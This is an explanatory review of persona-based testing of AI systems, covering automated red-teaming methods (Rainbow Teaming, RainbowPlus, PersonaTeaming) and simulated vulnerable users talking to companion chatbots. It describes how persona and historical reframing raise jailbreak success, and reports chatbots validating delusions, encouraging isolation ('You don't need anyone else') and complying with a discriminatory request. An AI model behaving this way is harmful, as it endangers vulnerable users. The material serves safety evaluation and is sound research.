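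The search started from three programs. Two let the language model choose each persona's position on the axes, writing personas one after another or in small batches, much as Elicitron's serial generation did. The third chose the positions by quasi-random sampling and used the model only to describe them in words. After about 100 iterations, only descendants of the third program remained.

This may be the most useful result for testers. It suggests that a simple sampling routine is better than a language model at deciding how varied a population should be, and that the model should do the writing. The evidence is partly circular, though, because two of the six scores compare the population with quasi-random points, which favours a program that places personas quasi-randomly. Paglieri and colleagues also ran the search only once because of the cost, so the same family might not win with different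 random seeds.

Stage two also changed. The original version explained each persona through formative memories, such as one man's frustrating afternoon on a golf course with his father. Later versions soon replaced these memories with descriptions of how the person thinks and acts. The program with the best average score writes first-person paragraphs like the one for Elias, and the program with the best hull volume writes lists of if–then rules.

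### Results on unseen questionnaires

The best generator reached a coverage of 0.82 on the ten held-out questionnaires, with 25 personas for each, compared with 0.73 for personas drawn at random from Nemotron and 0.65 for a prompt that simply asked for diversity. The other two baselines were the standard generator from Concordia, the simulation library that Paglieri and colleagues used, and a version that gave Gemma only the name of the person to play.

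Nemotron's 0.73 looks high for a dataset with few extreme people. The example of four personas suggests this is because the coverage radius is large in a small population, so people with moderate opinions can count as covering much of the space.

The results with 100 personas per questionnaire fit this explanation. The radius shrinks as the population grows, and clustering then costs more.

| Method, 100 personas | Coverage | Hull volume | Average distance | Dispersion (lower is better) | KL divergence (lower is better) |
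|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved generator | 0.59 | 0.68 | 3.07 | 2.15 | 26.8 |
| Prompt asking for diversity | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.35 | 2.57 | 20.7 |
| Concordia generator | 0.42 | 0.16 | 1.54 | 2.96 | 27.9 |
| Nemotron Personas | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 3.05 | 35.6 |
| Name only | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.74 | 3.32 | 41.2 |

In the larger population, the evolved generator stays first on coverage, but Nemotron falls from second place to fourth. The generator's lead over the simple prompt shrinks from 0.17 to 0.07, and the prompt does better on KL divergence. Paglieri and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the ordering and the margins persist.

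The average distances between personas help to explain that last result. On axes four units long, an even spread would give an average distance of about 2.1 with two axes or 2.6 with three. The evolved personas average 3.07, so they probably cluster near the extremes. This may suit a tester looking for edge cases. But even 100 evolved personas leave an empty region with an average radius of 2.15, more than half the length of an axis.

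### Language models at every step

These scores partly measure how well Gemma follows a description. Gemini chose the axes and wrote the statements, and Gemma wrote the personas and answered as them. Elias's description includes his threat score, and the questionnaire measures whether he feels threatened. One of Gemini's instructions was to give personas opinions related to the axes, "to ensure they are measurable by questionnaire".

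The Nemotron personas were written for general use. Their descriptions cover things like work, hobbies and health, so Gemma had to infer what each person would think about Viking warriors and Valhalla. As one would expect, they differed less on the questionnaire than personas written specifically for it. The prompt asking for diversity is a fairer comparison, and the evolved generator beat it by a smaller margin on coverage in the larger test.

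The axes are a more serious problem for anyone looking for unforeseen failures. The scores only measure variety along the axes Gemini proposed, so they don't fall if it overlooks some way in which users differ. Using a second model to check the list may not help much if both models overlook the same differences.

### Checking the personas against people

The best reply to these objections is Paglieri and colleagues' comparison of their personas with 1,000 human responses to a Big Five questionnaire, which uses axes chosen by psychologists. Almost all the personas (98 per cent) fell within the bounds of the human data, so few combined traits in a way that no respondent came near. But the personas covered only 62.9 per cent of the human distribution, which left over a third of it with no persona close by, even on five of the best-studied traits in psychology.

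The 98 per cent figure is the less impressive of the two because a few unusual respondents can stretch the bounds a long way. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) found that earlier measures of this general type were not robust to outliers. Some respondents may also be unusual only because they clicked carelessly. The data described in *Big 5 Personality Factor data collected online*, for example, come from people who took a 50-item personality test online.

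The 62.9 per cent is hard to judge without knowing how much of the same distribution a second group of people would cover. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) includes a similar comparison. It also evolves a program that writes personas, but scores them on how closely their conversations resemble those of real users, using 19 features such as message length and how often the user pushes back. On customer-service tasks for an online shop, groups of three real conversations scored 0.61 out of 1 for coverage, the evolved personas scored 0.60, and personas from a single prompt scored 0.10. Paglieri and colleagues measured coverage differently, so the numbers aren't comparable, but even real people can score well below the maximum.

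Scoring personas against real conversations also has a drawback, because the program loses marks for any persona that behaves unlike everyone on record, including one that resembles a rare user nobody has recorded yet. Testers who want realism and testers who want support coverage will therefore disagree about what to do with an odd persona. In a search for unforeseen failures, it seems better to keep the persona and let a person decide later whether any failure it reveals matters.

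Paglieri and colleagues also report realism ratings of 93.0 to 99.2 per cent. They used no crowdsourced raters, and a realistic description doesn't guarantee realistic behaviour. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, people read customer-service chats and judged 80 per cent of the real customers to be human, but only 47 per cent of the standard simulated ones. The evolved personas were judged human as often as the real customers.

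### Other models and open-ended scenes

When Paglieri and colleagues tried the evolved code with other language models, some diversity scores rose and others fell. This is not very surprising, since the search had tuned the code for Gemma. A tester who uses a different model should measure diversity again instead of relying on the published scores.

Two other tests used scenes instead of a questionnaire. In one, 25 personas each told friends a joke. The baseline personas kept returning to the same few subjects, such as skeletons, atoms and a snail at a car dealership, while the evolved personas' jokes ranged from dry wit to a dark joke about life rafts on the *Titanic*. In the other, two personas talked after a car crash. The baseline personas tended to stay polite even when a distracted driver had badly damaged their car. Some of the evolved pairs argued, and one argument ended with a demand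 to call the police.

This difference matters because testing a customer-service chatbot only with polite customers is not much of a test. Embeddings of the text also showed more variety for the evolved personas than for the baselines. But programs from later in the search, which had better questionnaire scores, did not produce steadily more varied behaviour. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that text diversity is hard to measure, and that variety in personas' stated preferences may not lead to variety in their behaviour. If the second explanation is right, further gains on questionnaires would help testers little.

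### Varied answers and product failures

None of these experiments had the personas use a product and counted the failures they found. Nakano and colleagues describe a direct test in which researchers would build a chatbot with known faults, let the simulated users talk to it, and count how many faults they exposed. They decided against it partly because one fault can make the rest of a conversation collapse, which hides the others. They also point out that developers normally fix the faults they find and test again, which is impractical to reproduce in an experiment.

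A rough comparison would be informative despite these difficulties. Researchers could send 25 evolved personas, 25 Nemotron personas and 25 personas from the simple prompt to the same faulty chatbot and compare the kinds of fault each group found.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* does include a test with live users, but of whether evolved personas improve training. The researchers trained one customer-service agent on conversations with standard simulated users, and another on a mixture that included the evolved personas. In 239 chats with 36 people, the first agent completed 29.5 per cent of tasks and the second 36.4 per cent. Unwanted actions fell from 18.6 to 10.2 per cent. The study is small, but it suggests that variety grounded in real behaviour can improve a product. It does not show whether the personas would have revealed a problem the developers had not thought of.

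The man with bromide poisoning is a reasonable test case for Persona Generators. Given a description of a nutrition chatbot, Gemini might well propose distrust of standard advice as one axis and willingness to experiment on oneself as another. The generator would then try to include a persona high on both, which a random sample of 25 Americans would not reliably contain. To find the failure, Gemma would still have to generate the idea of replacing chloride while playing that persona, and the diversity scores would be the same whether or not it did.

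## PersonaTeaming: personas in automated red-teaming

Elicitron's more extreme campers tended to bring out more latent needs, so varied personas might also help testers find harms. A team from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple tried this in automated red-teaming, where one language model writes attacks on another. Their method, PersonaTeaming, has the attacking model rewrite each test prompt as a particular person might put it, either a skilled manipulator or an ordinary user. Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the method on one target model in *Persona Teaming*. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) extended the test to six models and watched 11 practitioners try an interactive version.

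More attacks succeeded with expert personas, but it is much less clear that any persona revealed a harm the testers had not already listed.

### A grid of risks and styles

PersonaTeaming builds on earlier methods that get their variety from a grid. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid of 100 cells, each pairing one of ten categories of risk, such as self-harm or criminal planning, with one of ten styles of attack, such as role play or deliberate misspelling. The program tries to fill each cell with a prompt that gets an unsafe answer. At each step, it takes a prompt from one cell and picks another cell to aim for, favouring those where it has done badly so far. A language model rewrites the prompt to suit the new cell, and the target system answers it. A judge model then compares this answer with the one from the cell's existing prompt, and the program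 keeps whichever prompt got the more unsafe answer.

Against Llama 2, an open model from Meta, about 92 per cent of the final 100 prompts succeeded. The program filters out any rewrite too similar to its parent. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed this filter, the success rate rose to 99 per cent, but the prompts became much more alike because the program reused the most effective ones in many cells. A high success rate can therefore come from many near-copies of the same attack.

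*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) kept the grid but let each cell hold any number of prompts. Its judge gives each answer a probability of being unsafe, and the program keeps every prompt whose answer scores above 0.6. Against a small Mistral model, it kept about 10,400 prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. But all of them belong to cells defined before the run began. Dang and colleagues list this as a limitation, because a fixed list adapts poorly to kinds of harm that are not on it.

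### Adding a person to the prompt

PersonaTeaming keeps the RainbowPlus grid and adds an expert or everyday persona to each rewrite. An expert persona has a job, a professional background, a set of skills and often a motive. The two handwritten examples are a political strategist who wants to shape policy and a historian who wants to challenge Western accounts of the past. An everyday persona has more demographic detail, such as religion, politics and wealth, along with habits and worries. The two handwritten examples are a stay-at-home mother in Texas and a yoga instructor in Pittsburgh.

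Testers can use one fixed persona for every prompt or have the program generate personas to suit each prompt. The second option works in three steps:

1. **Generate.** GPT-4o reads the current prompt and writes a new persona for it. For a prompt about copyright, this might be someone who sells pirated books.
2. **Score.** GPT-4o rates the new persona and the current one from 0 to 1 on how well they suit the prompt. It considers their background, behaviour and skills, and whether they bring an unusual angle.
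3. **Select.** The persona with the higher score stays. If the new one scores 0.7 and the current one 0.6, the new one takes over. It also wins ties, which helps to stop the program from settling on a single favourite.

GPT-4o then rewrites the prompt in the chosen persona's voice, and the target responds. The scores are only GPT-4o's predictions of how effective each persona would be, because it picks the persona before the target receives the new prompt.

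Elicitron's serial generation and the Persona Generators search both aimed to make the personas in a group differ from one another. PersonaTeaming instead compares two personas at a time on how well they fit one prompt. Only the tie rule encourages a new persona to differ from earlier ones, so the variety comes largely from the prompts. The program still produced 200 distinct experts in the 2025 test.

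PersonaTeaming's personas also do less than the simulated users in the earlier examples. Each one shapes a one-line message and never reads the reply, so the method can't find harms that build up over a conversation.

### What the two main scores measure

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge marks as having produced an unsafe response, so it depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. In one experiment, Dang and colleagues counted every rewritten prompt separately. In another experiment in the same paper, they counted an original request as a success if any of its rewrites worked, which is much easier to achieve. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt with a 1 per cent chance of success on each try, which has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries (1 − 0.99^392).

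RainbowPlus averaged an attack success rate of 81.1 per cent in its own paper, which used the easier scoring rule, and 15.3 per cent as the baseline in PersonaTeaming, which counts every attempt. The two papers also used different targets and judges, so these figures can't be compared. PersonaTeaming does apply the same scoring rule to all its own conditions.

The diversity score is one minus Self-BLEU, a measure that *Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) proposed for detecting mode collapse. BLEU measures how much of one text's wording also appears in others. Self-BLEU compares each text in a set with the rest and averages the results. RainbowPlus and PersonaTeaming both use the simplest version, which counts single words and ignores their order.

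The diversity score (1 minus Self-BLEU) is based on shared wording, so it can be higher for two questions about the same danger than for two about different dangers. "What can replace chloride in food?" and "What can replace chloride in cleaner?" are about different dangers but share five of their six words, so Self-BLEU is 5/6, or 0.83, and the diversity score is 0.17. If the second question is instead "Name a seasoning like salt without the chloride.", both are about the same danger, but the only shared word is "chloride", which is one of six words in the first question and one of eight in the second. Leaving aside BLEU's correction for length, Self-BLEU is then about 0.15 and the diversity score is 0.85.

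PersonaTeaming's diversity score therefore measures variety in the wording of the prompts. It does not measure variety in the answers or in the harms.

### Results on six target models

The 2026 test used up to 150 seed prompts, the starting requests that the program rewrites. The targets were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. A round is one cycle of the search, in which the program tries several rewrites for one combination of risk, style and persona. The averages over all six models follow.

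| Method | Attack success rate | Diversity score | Rounds with any success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 0.153 | 0.592 | 0.582 |
| With the political strategist | 0.210 | 0.553 | 0.677 |
| With the historical revisionist | 0.257 | 0.580 | 0.780 |
| With the stay-at-home mother | 0.143 | 0.565 | 0.545 |
| With the yoga instructor | 0.133 | 0.633 | 0.553 |
| With generated experts | 0.223 | 0.632 | 0.622 |
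| With generated everyday users | 0.160 | 0.670 | 0.608 |

Generated expert personas did better than the baseline, RainbowPlus without a persona, on both main scores: their success rate was 46 per cent higher and their diversity 7 per cent higher. Generated everyday users produced the most varied prompts but succeeded hardly more often than the baseline. The historical revisionist had the highest success rate, with diversity slightly below the baseline. Both fixed everyday users succeeded less often than the baseline.

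PersonaTeaming reports average diversity scores of 0.58 for the historical revisionist and 0.55 for the political strategist, but its results for the individual models average to 0.54 and 0.50. The averages for the fixed personas are therefore a little doubtful, though the same personas fall below the baseline either way.

The 2025 version reported a much larger improvement, of "up to 144.1%". That figure comes only from the historical revisionist tested on GPT-4o, where the success rate rose from 0.11 to 0.28. Averaged over six models, the same persona's gain was 68 per cent. Both fixed everyday users also beat the baseline in 2025, with success rates of 0.13 against 0.11, but this advantage disappeared once the team added the other models. It was never very secure because, with about 2,000 prompts per condition, a gap of 0.02 is roughly two standard errors even if all the prompts are independent,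 which several rewrites of the same prompt are not.

The benefit also varied a lot between targets. Generated experts raised the success rate on GPT-4o from 0.11 to 0.23, but left it at 0.19 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A tester working with a different model may not see a gain of 46 per cent.

### Motives and everyday detail

Deng and colleagues suggest that different parts of a persona affect different scores. Age, family, location and daily routine make the prompts more varied by adding new settings and vocabulary, but they don't make a prompt any more likely to get past a model's safeguards. A stated motive and the skills to pursue it do seem to help with that, and the expert personas have both.

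This explanation is sensible and fits Elicitron's advice that circumstances matter more than an unusual identity, but the experiment did not isolate it. Experts and everyday users differ in many ways, and the handwritten strategist's skills include manipulation and spreading misinformation. A cleaner test would give the yoga instructor a strong motive and change nothing else.

Everyday detail does not reliably raise diversity either. The stay-at-home mother persona has a long, detailed description, but its prompts were less varied than the baseline's, probably because they all drew on the same few details. Using many personas seems to matter at least as much as everyday detail. Replacing one fixed expert with many generated ones raised diversity from 0.553 or 0.580 to 0.632, while switching from generated experts to generated everyday users added only 0.038 more.

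Diversity also depends on RainbowPlus's grid of categories and styles. When the team generated personas without it, average diversity fell below the baseline, to 0.510 for experts and 0.535 for everyday users. In two of the six tests, the everyday users' diversity score fell to about 0.1, meaning their prompts shared nearly all their words. The winning program in Persona Generators likewise used ordinary code to produce variety.

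### More successes or more kinds of success

Personas could raise the success rate by finding new weaknesses or by exploiting the same ones more often. The share of rounds with at least one success helps to tell these apart. In the GPT-4o test, each condition had 200 rounds of ten rewrites. RainbowPlus alone had a success rate of 0.11 and at least one success in 44 per cent of rounds. With generated experts, these figures were 0.23 and 47 per cent, which means about 240 more successes but only about six more successful rounds. Most of the gain seems to have come from more rewrites succeeding in rounds where at least one would have succeeded anyway.

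The historical revisionist did reach further, succeeding in 78 per cent of rounds on GPT-4o, largely by moving requests into an earlier era. But RainbowPlus already has a historical style of attack, and the words that best distinguished its successful prompts from its failures were about history. The persona apparently found many more places where a known attack works, which a developer would want to know, but not a new kind of attack.

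The best evidence for new strategies comes from the generated personas. Words about storytelling and persuasion stood out in the everyday users' successful prompts, and words about narrative and spin also featured in the experts'. Personas therefore seem to have widened the range of approaches that worked. However, this evidence is only a list of ten distinctive terms per method, and the team did not count how many separate strategies each method found.

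### Errors by the judge

All these figures also depend on GPT-4o, which served as the judge as well as writing the attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge's mistakes affect the measured success rate:

measured rate = (share of unsafe answers caught × true rate) + (share of safe answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

In one example, two systems each give unsafe answers exactly half the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80 per cent of each system's answers. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so their success rates appear to be 0.60 and 0.46.

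The same thing could happen between methods of attack. Suppose that 10 per cent of answers are truly unsafe both with and without generated experts, and that the judge catches 90 per cent of those. If it also wrongly flags 7 per cent of the safe answers to ordinary prompts, the measured rate is 0.153, the baseline's score. If it wrongly flags 15 per cent of the safe answers to prompts written with personas, the measured rate is 0.225, almost exactly the generated experts' score. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but it is plausible, because a judge might well flag a lurid story more readily than a dry answer on the same subject.

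Checking a sample of the automatic judge's verdicts by hand would largely show whether it is reliable. Samvelyan and colleagues did this for Rainbow Teaming and found that GPT-4 agreed with people 81 per cent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another (83 per cent). In their cybersecurity test, though, the automatic judge marked every prompt as a success, while human experts accepted between 80 and 94 per cent. Deng and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that their judge was imperfect and suggested human checks as future work, but the 2026 version of their paper does not report any.

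Some successes are also debatable. In one that the team highlights, a mother wants to make a case for keeping a gun at home despite legal restrictions. Many people would regard a persuasive answer as ordinary political argument.

### Known harms at every stage

The seed prompts came from *HarmBench*, a collection of 510 harmful requests on subjects including cybercrime, harassment and copyright violation. To make it, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 summarise the acceptable-use policies of four AI companies. Several of the researchers then used the summary as a guide to write requests that would break laws or widely held norms. PersonaTeaming therefore starts with harms that somebody has already thought to forbid. It also sorts them into risk categories from another fixed list and has a judge apply a preset idea of what is unsafe.

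A target could still produce a harm that is on none of these lists. The judge might miss it, or count it as one more success without recording that it was different. One measure in Rainbow Teaming was even stricter and counted an unsafe answer only if it belonged to the risk category assigned to the prompt, so a model that responded with another kind of harm would have passed.

Neither version of PersonaTeaming reports how many kinds of harm it found, or whether any fell outside the seed categories. The 2025 test produced few enough unsafe answers that people could have read them all and sorted them by kind.

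The more basic obstacle is that the everyday-user personas write attacks instead of using the product as such people would. Whatever the persona, GPT-4o's instructions are to turn the seed into a new harmful prompt. The yoga instructor, for example, prefers natural remedies, may distrust mainstream medicine, and uses AI for health research, which makes her fairly similar to the man who replaced his table salt with bromide. If she had asked her own questions about diet and supplements, she might have run into a similar failure. Instead, the program had her rephrase requests from a list of known abuses. Her low success rate shows that she makes a poor attacker, but it is little evidence of whether the target is safe for yoga instructors.

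Attack success rate is a poor measure of unanticipated harm because it counts all successful attacks equally. One answer that reveals a new problem is worth more to a developer than a hundred that confirm an old one. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red-teaming often serves as an "existence proof", where one example is enough to show that a problem exists. For that purpose, testers need to read the examples, and the success rate hardly matters.

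### Eleven practitioners try the tool

In the 2026 user study, 11 people who evaluated or red-teamed generative AI for a living read the examples. They spent about ten minutes rewriting prompts by hand, another ten using Rainbow Teaming's categories and styles, and then half an hour with an interactive tool that rewrote prompts using personas the participants had written.

All the participants were surprised by some of the prompts the tool made from their personas, and said they would not have thought of those directions. One participant wrote a first-person persona of a product designer. The tool produced a message from a designer who was tired of spending time on accessibility and wanted help arguing against the needs of disabled people, and the model complied. Discrimination was already a known risk, but this participant hadn't thought that a frustrated designer's request could lead to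 it. Personas seem to have been best at finding new routes like this to known harms.

Several participants also said that suggestions they did not follow had helped them when they were stuck or led them to a different idea of their own. The attack success rate does not measure this benefit, which may be the best reason to use personas in red-teaming, with a person deciding which unusual ideas are worth pursuing.

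Participants who wrote more personas had fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.68), while those who made more edits to the rewritten prompts had more (0.79). The person who wrote the most personas had no successes. With 11 people and half an hour each, this may only mean that writing personas left less time for editing. These results also don't show which participants found the most unusual problems.

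The way people described their personas also affected what they were willing to ask. Ten of the 11 wrote at least one persona about themselves, usually with hobbies and personal background, and they tended to hold back from harmful requests when writing as "I". They were more willing to make such requests when writing as an invented character, for example a spy who had worked undercover in Moscow. Fictional characters may therefore suit testers who want severe attacks, while personas that resemble the testers would presumably show more about what goes wrong for ordinary people.

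The comparison with the other two methods is weak. The persona session always came last, so participants had already practised on the same sort of task, as in the 2007 tent interviews. It also lasted three times as long as either of the other sessions. In addition, the team recruited participants through its own network. Deng and colleagues accept these limitations and treat their results as hypotheses to test in a larger study.

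### Stereotyped personas

One participant remarked that most of the rewritten prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group, not like a member of it. Deng and colleagues noticed something similar in their own tests, and they warn that generated personas can be "fairly stereotypical". They are especially concerned that personas defined by race, religion or wealth can become caricatures, and that testers may start to treat a vulnerable group as a convenient means of attack rather than as people the testing is meant to protect.

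PersonaTeaming recommends that personas describe what people do and their circumstances, such as working nights or caring for a parent, instead of what their group is supposedly like. For sensitive subjects, it recommends having someone from the community review the persona or help write it. It also advises testers to check who is missing from a set of personas, and to report both the personas that produced harm and those that didn't.

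Stereotyping is a practical problem for testers as well as an ethical one. If GPT-4o writes every retired farmer as the same suspicious old man, adding more farmer personas will not produce the questions real farmers ask. The prompts may still differ enough in wording to get a high diversity score.

Deng and colleagues say these personas should be used to check whether a model is equally safe for everyone. A model might refuse a dangerous request in formal English but comply when a rural retiree or a non-native speaker makes the same request. Their experiment could not detect such a difference, because GPT-4o changed the request along with the voice. Testers would have to keep the request the same and vary only the person making it.

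## EmoAgent: simulated vulnerable users and companion chatbots

PersonaTeaming's one-line attacks can't reveal harms that develop over a longer conversation. These harms are a particular concern with companion chatbots, which people use as friends, partners or confidants. *EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) had simulated users with mental health difficulties talk to popular characters on Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented personalities. The simulated users answered clinical questionnaires before and after the conversations, and their scores got worse in more than 34.4 per cent of the simulations.

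Lawsuits allege that Character.AI's chatbots pushed children to suicide and self-harm, as The News International reported in *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business...* (2026). The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In December, it announced a winning bid of over $32 million for the app, though a court still had to approve the sale (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026).

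### Ten rounds with a character

Qiu and colleagues based each simulated user on the kind of profile cognitive behavioural therapists draw up, which connects a person's history to their core beliefs and ways of coping. They made three users each for depression, delusion and psychosis. The four chatbot characters included versions of the Joker and Sukuna, a villain from a Japanese manga.

Each user had eight ten-round conversations with every character in each of two response styles the app offered. That gives 24 conversations for each combination of condition, character and style, so one conversation changes a rate by about four percentage points. The full design implies 576 conversations, but an appendix to the study mentions about 400.

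EmoAgent measured depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that asks how often nine symptoms have bothered someone over the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total of up to 27. EmoAgent used the Peters Delusions Inventory for delusion and the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale for psychosis.

Any rise in the score counted as deterioration, even from 14 to 15 for a depressed user. With such a sensitive rule, chance alone could produce a substantial rate. Suppose the chatbot has no effect, 30 per cent of users get the same score twice, and the rest are equally likely to go up or down. Then 35 per cent will count as having deteriorated. Much higher rates would be hard to explain by chance, but they could still arise if the model simulating the user plays an ill person more intensely as a conversation goes on.

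The study did not include healthy simulated users talking to the same characters, which would have been a useful comparison. Qiu and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions about real people from the simulations.

### What a simulated patient's score measures

A higher score means only that a model playing an ill person gave more severe answers after the chat than before it. No real person was distressed. The score may have risen because the chatbot's character was cruel, or because a gloomy conversation made gloomy answers more likely.

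Models also fill in these questionnaires differently from people. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared patients simulated by 17 language models with real respondents who had the same total scores. The simulated patients' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less. Among real people with PHQ-9 totals of 15 to 24, 10 to 15 per cent of answers were "not at all", because even quite depressed people usually lack some symptoms. Among the simulated patients, only 0 to 4.5 per cent were. The models tended to give every patient nearly every symptom at a middling level.

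The models also played patients as more severely ill than instructed. A PHQ-9 score of 5 to 9 indicates mild depression, but the median for patients meant to be mildly depressed was 12. The median for those meant to be severely depressed was 25, so a chatbot could raise that score by only two points.

*The Average Patient* tested whether pretending alone could explain this, using data from a study in which students pretended to have symptoms after an injury to get money off their tuition. Those students answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as genuinely injured students with the same totals. No model playing an injured student did so more than 0.37 times as often, so people are apparently much better at faking a patient than these models were.

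Published sets of detailed personas helped only partly, and all 17 models still varied 1.6 to 4.8 times less than real people. Giving the model a real respondent's symptom profile worked better, restoring half to two thirds of the variation in interviews. These tests didn't cover whether a model's score changes sensibly during a conversation, as EmoAgent needed it to. But the results are a reason to distrust small changes in score, and to doubt that three simulated patients with the same condition differ much from one another.

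Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, partly defend simulation by arguing that human experts who test a chatbot are also only playing patients, so the conversation can't harm them as it might harm someone who is ill. Their own simulated patients, who have alcohol use disorder, have scores for feelings such as hopelessness that change in response to what the chatbot says. Researchers can use these scores to follow a decline over several sessions. But the scores are still a model's guess about how a patient would feel, and the similar weakness of human role-play doesn't show that they are right.

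Simulated patients are also difficult to check against real ones. *PSI-Bench* (2026) compares simulated depressed patients with human conversations, but the human conversations were crowd-sourced or acted because privacy rules made real clinical records unavailable.

### Scoring the chatbot instead

A better answer to the objection is to judge what the chatbot says instead of measuring the simulated user's distress. A reply that encourages someone to stop sleeping is dangerous even if the user in the test is simulated. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with a test called SIM-VAIL, the most thorough follow-up so far.

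The researchers combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive–compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want from the chatbot, such as reassurance, approval for a risky plan, or a close relationship. Each of the 30 resulting users had three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine language models, for a total of 810. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users. A judge model scored the replies from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk.

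Worrying replies were most common with users who had psychosis or mania and least common with those who had obsessive–compulsive disorder. Scores also rose as conversations went on. Weilnhammer and colleagues attribute this to a loop driven by ordinarily supportive behaviour, in which the chatbot validates a suspicious belief, the user becomes more certain, and the chatbot then validates a stranger one.

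To test this explanation, they replaced a reply that had scored 7 or more with a safer one and let each conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower than in an unaltered copy. So a bad reply does make later ones worse, though not by much.

The simulated users, however, were instructed to steer the chatbot towards a safety failure while staying in character. Rewriting just one of their messages to be calmer made the chatbot's next reply safer. Part of the rise over a conversation may therefore come from the user continuing to press, which some real users do but many don't.

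Weilnhammer and colleagues also had 27 doctors rate 375 single exchanges, producing 488 ratings. The doctors considered 80 per cent of the user messages broadly plausible or genuine, and only 1 per cent clearly artificial. Their safety ratings correlated with the judge model's at 0.49, slightly higher than the 0.41 between two doctors rating the same exchange. This is encouraging, but the doctors agreed so little with each other that it is an easy standard to meet. None of the ten doctors who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. Doctors who see one message at a time also can't notice that all the depressed users are much alike.

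The scores also depended on which model played the users and judged the replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, almost the lowest possible score, when Claude models did both jobs, and 1.9 when GPT-5 did. The 1.9 was still better than any other chatbot's score in the main test, but the other chatbots were not tested with GPT-5's users.

### Vulnerable users or varied ones

EmoAgent did not vary the diversity of its simulated users. Every condition had three users, and the study did not compare them with a more uniform or more varied group. Its finding came from the researchers' decision to simulate people with depression, delusion and psychosis. They already suspected that such people were at risk, and they chose questionnaires to match.

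Weilnhammer and colleagues' results support this reading. Unlike EmoAgent, their study had a control group of psychologically healthy adults, who wanted the same six things from the chatbot as the vulnerable users did. The replies to the healthy users were significantly less worrying, so a varied panel of healthy people would presumably have revealed much less of the worrying behavior.

But their grid also shows that varying what simulated users want can reveal failures even after testers have decided which kinds of people to worry about. Simulated users with obsessive–compulsive disorder generally got safe replies, except when they wanted to depend on the chatbot or to plan something risky. A tester who simulated only the obvious case, someone looking for reassurance about an intrusive thought, would have concluded that the chatbots handled the condition well.

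The failures that simulated users reveal depend on how those users vary. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) turned 18 documented cases of harm into 2,160 scenarios by changing the user's age, gender and income, with five versions of each combination. This works well for testing whether a chatbot treats a poor teenager worse than a rich pensioner, but it is poorly suited to finding kinds of cases not among the original 18, because the method deliberately keeps the original pattern of harm in every version.

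### Companion apps in 2026

SIM-VAIL tested language models without the instructions and filters that companies add to their products. Two other studies tested the companion apps themselves.

In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested Replika, one of the oldest companion apps. Gemini 2.5 Flash played nine personas that a clinical psychologist had helped choose. Each persona first spent 40 exchanges getting to know its companion, because these apps can behave differently on a new account. It then went through four scenarios specific to its condition and five shared by all personas, each limited to 15 turns. Another model checked each of the persona's messages before it was sent and had it rewritten if it didn't sound like the persona.

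Overall, 15.2 per cent of Replika's replies were harmful, but the rate depended heavily on the user and the situation.

| Simulated users | Harmful replies | Worst scenario specific to the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorder | 26.6% | Making up for eating, and social judgement (62.5% each) |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 14.5% | Substance use (56.2%) |
| Depression | 11.6% | Withdrawal from other people (46.9%) |
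| Incel (a misogynistic online community) | 7.5% | Violent fantasy (31.2%) |
| Anxiety | 7.3% | None (0% in all four) |

The depression results are the most useful for someone looking for unforeseen failures. None of Replika's replies was harmful when the user was actively suicidal, but nearly half were when the user was withdrawing from friends, with replies such as "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." A test limited to suicide risk, like VERA-MH, would have missed this. All the harmful replies to anxious users came from the shared scenarios, such as risky sexual role play, which again suggests that situations matter at least as much as identities.

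Before the team wrote its labels, Juneja read 100 exchanges from the conversations without a fixed list of categories. About 91 per cent of Replika's replies were supportive or mirrored what the user had said. When a user said they intended to do something dangerous, 72 per cent of those supportive replies were harmful. The same personas on Character.AI got harmful replies 35.7 per cent of the time.

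These rates are approximate. GPT-5 labelled the replies as harmful or not, and its labels matched the researchers' on 86.8 per cent of a sample of 250. If about 15 per cent of replies are harmful, labelling every reply safe would achieve nearly the same accuracy, about 85 per cent. The rates for whole conditions are based on 186 to 372 replies, but those for scenarios specific to one condition are based on a few dozen at most.

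Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) focused on suicide and tested newer products in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. Most of the team came from Singapore's media and technology regulator. They wrote six personas, from a teenage girl to an elderly widow, and made two versions of each, one with suicidal thoughts and one with a definite plan. The simulated users had 960 conversations of 20 turns each with eight chatbots, three of which were Character.AI characters. GPT-5.4 checked each reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as glorifying suicide or shaming the user.

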